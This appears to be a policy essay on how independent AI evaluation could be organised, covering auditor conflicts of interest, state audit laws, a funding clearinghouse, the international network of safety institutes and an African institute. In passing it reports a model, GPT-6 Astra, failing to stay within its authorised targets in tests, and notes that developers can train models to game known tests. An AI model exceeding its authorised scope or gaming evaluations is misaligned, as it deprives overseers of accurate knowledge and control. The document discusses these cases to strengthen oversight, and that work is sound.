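Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how an evaluator's other business with a developer can add to the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a damaging report could hurt the two companies' joint sales. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators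 should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Working without a fee reduces auditors' dependence on developers but does not remove it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI could cancel or restrict if it disliked the pilot's results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it still relies on developers for access to their models and the computing needed to run them.

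### Audits under state law

A law can require developers to have an auditor, as Illinois will from 2027 under SB 315. A developer that falls out with one firm will then have to find another. But the requirement alone does not make auditors independent. If developers can choose from several firms, they can look for the most lenient one, and the firms have to compete for their business.

A California bill, SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained legal protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. That would have rewarded developers for accepting scrutiny, but a mistaken certificate could have left a victim without compensation. The certifying bodies would also have had a reason to keep developers happy, unless the attorney general was willing to withdraw the bodies'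 approval.

The bill AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. A register makes bad auditors easier to identify, which is useful in a profession with few established firms, but developers would still choose and pay their own auditors.

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access for testing. This makes evaluation cheaper for universities and non-profits, but developers may still have considerable influence over which ones get access.

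### A clearinghouse between developers and auditors

Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, a clearinghouse would choose the auditor instead of the developer. A federal body would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that joined would pay fees into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign a firm to each audit and pay for the audit from the fund. In the example above, the auditor's income the following year would no longer depend on whether the developer liked the report.

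Assigning auditors is the most valuable part of the plan. American financial auditing shows why accreditation may not be enough. A public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, but the companies still choose and pay those firms. NTIA's *Financial assurance* records suggestions for a similar board for AI, which would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Such a board could punish a firm that had clearly covered something up, but it would have more trouble with one that was slightly too generous every year.

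Because developers would join the clearinghouse voluntarily, a company that feared a strict auditor could stay out or leave after a bad report, and the fund would lose that company's fees. Congress could solve this by making membership compulsory for the largest developers. Government departments and insurers could also help by dealing only with members.

The clearinghouse would also have few qualified evaluators to choose from. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the clearinghouse barred every organisation with recent ties to a developer, it might have nobody left to assign. It would probably have to accept some ties at first, disclose them, and use the fund to help new firms start.

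A federal clearinghouse would also face some of the political pressure that affects other federal bodies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes an alternative in which an independent non-profit would hold the money, set eligibility rules and approve methods with advice from industry and civil society. A non-profit could avoid direct control by the president, but it would have no power to make developers grant access.

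Neither design settles who would act if an audit found that a model was dangerous.

### What the international network does

Sharing the work with other governments avoids the commercial conflict of interest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each pays for its own institute, and the network has no power over developers or its members. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA.

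The network's joint tests have mostly been about how to test models. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, and looked at how small differences in procedure affected the results. Singapore and Japan then led a test of safeguards in ten languages, which found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, including their cyber skills and their tendency to leak sensitive information.

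These exercises make national results easier to compare. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they can find out whether the cause is the wording of the questions, the tools or chance. But taking part does not give a country early access to the next model from OpenAI or Google. Developers give that access to particular institutes, such as AISI.

The United States was the network's first chair and was still a member in 2026, but the White House still asked American developers in September to withhold new models from AISI, another member. The network can therefore help institutes improve their testing, but it cannot guarantee them access to new models.

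### How much duplication could sharing save?

Under the earlier assumptions about an institute's workload, fully testing 20 models a year would take about 44 evaluators. If all ten members did this separately, they would need about 440. If two institutes ran each evaluation and shared the results with the rest, about 87 would be enough, or fewer than nine per member, and the second team would still provide a check on the first.

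Those savings depend on members trusting one another and developers allowing the sharing, and neither is certain. An evaluator who knows how to get a biological weapons recipe out of a model cannot send the method to ten governments without increasing the risk of a leak. A developer may agree to work with one institute it knows well but refuse nine unfamiliar ones. Members could share conclusions more widely than methods, but a government that receives only a conclusion has to take it on trust.

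The other drawback is dependence, because the British and American institutes would probably do most of the work. A small country would rely on AISI, which relies on American companies, which may have to defer to the White House. The dispute in September interrupted that chain for several weeks. A small country with no testers of its own would have had no other source of information, and might not have known what information it lacked.

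Small countries could reduce the risk by specialising. Singapore, for example, has worked on languages, and another member might concentrate on attacks on electricity grids. Each country would then have something the others wanted, which would make it harder to leave out. Each would also employ a few people who could read a British evaluation critically and notice what it did not cover.

### An African institute, and Britain's offer of help

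The strongest reason for a regional institute is that foreign testers may overlook local dangers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. Only 26.8% of the African states the paper examined showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya belongs to the international network, but no African country had a dedicated institute at the time.

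Their plan also includes an annual forum at the African Union level and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Amharic or Hausa. They emphasise different risks from AISI, and describe false AI-generated content inflaming ethnic conflict in Ethiopia and OpenAI's discovery that somebody had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's election.

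A continental body makes financial sense, since few African governments could pay for a team like AISI's on their own. The Atlantic Council thinks building regional capacity may be more valuable than creating isolated national institutes, and mentions the Smart Africa AI Council as a starting point. It also warns against leaving evaluation to a few countries in the Global North.

An African institute would face problems of access and politics. It could test any model that is already on sale or free to download, which covers much of what affects African users. But it would probably learn little about unreleased models unless developers gave it access or another institute shared its findings. Member governments might also dislike its conclusions. Segun and colleagues worry about surveillance by African states as well as manipulation from abroad, and an institute that answered only to those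 states might avoid studying their surveillance, even though it was founded partly to do so.

Britain's offer to share AISI's expertise, part of its plans for the G20, could help such a body start. AISI already gives away Inspect, its testing software, and could train staff or lend evaluators for a few months. This would save a new institute years of trial and error. British help should not determine what the institute tests, because Britain's priorities leave out discrimination and many other issues that Segun and colleagues care about. Britain also cannot pass on its access to models, which developers have granted only to AISI.

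### Would more institutes mean a patchwork of tests?

Developers and some governments worry that every new institute will bring another set of demands. In a CEPA article, a fellow sponsored by Google warns that competing national standards could leave companies with overlapping and confusing evaluations, citing separate efforts by the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations.

The objection is right about paperwork and compulsory rules. If ten countries each required a different safety report before release, a developer would spend a lot of time rewriting the same information, and the extra work would burden a start-up more than OpenAI. Governments could avoid most of this work by agreeing on one set of documents and accepting one another's results. They could also divide the models among themselves, so that a developer dealt with one or two institutes for each release.

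The objection is much weaker when applied to having different tests. OpenAI and AISI got very different results when they tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets, and a single international test might have missed the problem. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test they know in advance, which is harder if several institutes keep some of their tasks secret.

Most institutes currently cannot require anything of developers, so the burden on developers is modest, though it may grow as countries pass laws. Governments that want to prevent a patchwork should standardise how institutes describe a test, including the model version, tools, safeguards and number of attempts. The institutes could then choose different tasks and still compare results.

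### When a test reassures people too much

An official test might do harm if people mistake it for a guarantee. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a test finds 70% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a serious flaw falls from 10% to about 3%, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model is safe.

The benefit of a test depends on how people respond to the result. If a hospital uses the model just as it would have without the test, its risk falls by about two-thirds. If it responds to the result by letting the model control three times as much equipment without supervision, nearly all of the benefit disappears. The objection therefore has some merit, particularly for tests of unusual dangers, where nobody knows how many flaws the evaluators miss.

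Abolishing official tests would not solve the problem, because companies would still publish reassuring results of their own. A clean report from an evaluator the developer chose may mislead people more, since readers may not know what the evaluator was forbidden to examine. Institutes can reduce the danger by publishing a short list of what they did not test, giving each result an expiry date, and objecting when a company uses their name in advertising. Private evaluators can do some of this too. METR said publicly that Anthropic's redactions covered important evidence, so readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

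### What only a state can do

Governments would have to keep control of tests that use secret knowledge of weapons or hacking. A few private experts could get security clearances, but officials would still have to decide what to show them and check how they used that information.

Only a state can compel a developer to provide access, delay a release by law, or order its own hospitals and ministries to prepare. It can also warn allies through intelligence channels without telling the public. A private auditor who discovers an urgent danger can call the developer and perhaps a government contact, but neither is required to respond.

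Outsiders do other work as well as a government institute, or better. Evaluators embedded at a developer can follow a model through months of training, which AISI's usual tests before release do not allow. Specialists such as Apollo know more about deception by AI models than most governments are likely to, and universities have time for research that may not produce a usable test for years. A private evaluator can also investigate the institute itself. After its accident in July, AISI planned to have METR do this.

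Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked in the AP what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. NTIA's report suggests that the government should be able to conduct its own evaluations and act as a backstop when private audits are inadequate. The backstop need not take a large team. If auditors did all 80 evaluations in the example of 20 models and four risk areas, and an institute repeated one in five without announcing which, the institute would need about nine evaluators. At $300,000 each, they would cost $2.7 million a year, which even the American centre could afford. The institute would also need more people for the classified tests and the right to access the same models as the auditors.
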